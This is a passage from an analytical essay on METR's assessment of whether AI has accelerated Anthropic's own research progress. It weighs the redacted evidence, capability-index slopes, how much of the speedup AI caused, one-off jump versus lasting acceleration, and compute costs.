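The bigger problem is that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, from which Anthropic cut more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The cuts included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the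 details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

McCandlish has a reasonable argument against publishing the details, but it doesn't help an outsider decide whether METR is right. Even the people who saw the evidence found several plausible ways to interpret much of it. A second evaluator could examine the same records without publishing them. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress should subpoena the company, and Mowshowitz supports this.

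Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original share filing as a plan to make AI improve AI, and the company expects its success against rivals to depend on this. Investors might therefore welcome news that progress has doubled. But according to METR, the company's public report in August had understated its progress, so a suspicion of hype doesn't fit all the facts.

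### Comparing two slopes

The main evidence in the public version is Anthropic's variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It dated each unreleased model from the day most employees could use it, because a model can help with research months before customers see it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three such models finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newest unreleased models.

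| Estimate | Rate since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| Main analysis, 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The index's arbitrary zero and unit don't affect a comparison of slopes, but the comparison assumes that a point at the top of the scale is worth as much as a point lower down. Suppose the best model scores 100 one year, 110 the next and 129 the year after. The second rise is then 1.9 times as large as the first. But if points above 110 were worth half as much, the second rise would be only 9.5, and there would have been no acceleration.

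The wide range in the table's third row comes largely from this problem. Brinsa explains that the result depends on METR's assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The confidence interval for the main analysis covers only errors in the models' scores, so it leaves out this uncertainty.

The figure of 1.4 for all developers also needs explaining. METR suggests that Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the early scores were too low, Anthropic's progress may have accelerated less than it appears.

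In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, in which advanced mathematics has more influence at the top. He pays more attention to Anthropic's version because programming matters more for starting a feedback loop. Anthropic's index is therefore suitable for studying the loop, but a poor guide to abilities that developers can't easily test.

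### How much of the increase came from AI

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but stresses this is very uncertain. It thinks other factors played a large part in the late 2025 speedup. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

If we take the 80% literally, AI would have less than doubled the company's rate of progress. Progress at twice the old rate is an increase of 100%, of which AI would account for 80 percentage points. Without AI, the company would have progressed at 1.2 times the old rate, so AI would have sped it up by a factor of about 1.7. Anthropic's threshold refers to progress "attributable to AI", so this could affect whether the company has reached it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not conduct the investigation, thinks it already has.

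The interviews support both explanations. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Staff who voted with emoji in informal Slack polls estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence.

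Even a twelvefold gain for each person would be compatible with a doubling for the company. By Amdahl's law, if half the time on a project is spent waiting for training runs, making the rest twelve times faster speeds up the whole project only about 1.8 times. Trying more ideas also yields less if researchers had been trying the best ones first.

Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models first appeared in 2024, during METR's earlier period, so their arrival alone can't explain why Anthropic sped up after October 2025, but later improvements to the same methods could be part of the explanation.

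### A jump or a lasting change

Ramez Naam, who had proposed the square law in 2014, returned to the subject shortly before METR finished. He accepted that AI was already helping to improve itself, but he read the evidence as showing that the level of ability had risen while the rate of progress had not kept climbing.

| | One-off jump | Lasting faster rate | Continuing acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
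| Usual yearly rise | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Next year | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Year after | 10 | 19 | 36 |

The three cases look the same after the first fast year. Mowshowitz grants that Anthropic's released models could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by the old rate of progress, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. METR more cautiously finds that the unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible than a one-off jump. Naam wrote before METR published its findings on these models. Those findings count against a single jump but don't establish the continuing acceleration in the last column, which an intelligence explosion would require. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further, and considers even faster acceleration a significant risk. It saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress within a year, though its view of the bottlenecks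 changed several times during the work.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, also estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues, using one survey of engineers, put the feedback at roughly 0.56 of the required strength. If Naam means the same threshold, his estimate would put it at only 0.1 to 0.2. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, feedback that weak would eventually make progress only 11 to 25% faster than with no feedback.

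METR's central estimate implies that AI raised progress by about 67%, much more than Naam estimates. But at the low end of METR's range, total progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it raised progress by about 23%, which agrees with Naam. His estimate is therefore on the pessimistic side, but METR's range doesn't rule it out.

### Who specifies the tasks

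Ball accepts METR's findings as good evidence of what he calls weak recursion, in which a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself. For example, smiths used iron tools to produce more iron, and railways carried the materials to build more railways. He sees almost no evidence of strong recursion, in which a technology plans and carries out the development of its own successor without help. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects that people specified most of those tasks, following goals that managers had set.

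METR's account of the work is largely consistent with his. Its interviewees said that AI mostly assisted researchers and could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though there were "signs of life". Salvaggio describes similar evidence from an experiment in the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished human papers, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents handled the engineering but kept following approaches that had plainly failed. The experiment was very small, but choosing a question and knowing when to start again are also the skills that automatically marked benchmarks are least likely to measure.

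Ball's distinction matters more for who controls AI development than for how fast it goes. The economists' condition for self-sustaining acceleration is the same whoever chooses the tasks. Progress at a company whose people made every important decision could therefore still accelerate for a long time, provided those decisions didn't become the bottleneck. A system that designed its successors without human help might improve slowly. Ball expects that weak recursion could bring faster progress over the next year than anything so far.

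### Speed and the cost of it

The remaining objection is that Anthropic may have progressed faster by spending more on computation. Other sceptics, including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, criticised the lack of publishable evidence or pointed out that spending on computation seemed to be growing even faster than capabilities. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. Ball replies that this leaves out the computation used to run models. Anthropic's agents use this computation to write software, design experiments and produce training data, and every leading company has increased it enormously since METR's earlier period.

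Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for computers under contracts running into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. Anthropic didn't expect the full capacity until December 2026, so much of this spending can't have caused the acceleration that METR measured. But Ball's point about running models doesn't depend on these contracts, and it also fits METR's view that AI caused most of the increase, because AI agents need computers to work on.

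METR compared Anthropic with its own past, but the company's staff, chips, budget and models had all changed in the meantime, which limits what we can infer about efficiency. If agents do ten times as much research because a company runs ten times as many of them, no agent has become more efficient. The higher scores of Anthropic's newer models also don't show how much computation each model needed to reach them.

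Suppose a ten-person research team finishes one project a month at a cost of $200,000, then finishes two a month after the company adds AI agents. If the agents cost $600,000 a month, the extra project costs three times as much as the first, but the company might gladly pay if it couldn't find ten more researchers as good. If the agents cost $50,000 a month, the extra project costs a quarter as much as the first. The company doubles its speed in both cases, but adding agents is cheaper than adding people only in the second. Even then, the agents might depend on the ten people for their ideas. To compare a model with a human researcher, we would have to give each the same research problem and count what each used, as METR did for a single contest with its expenditure horizon.
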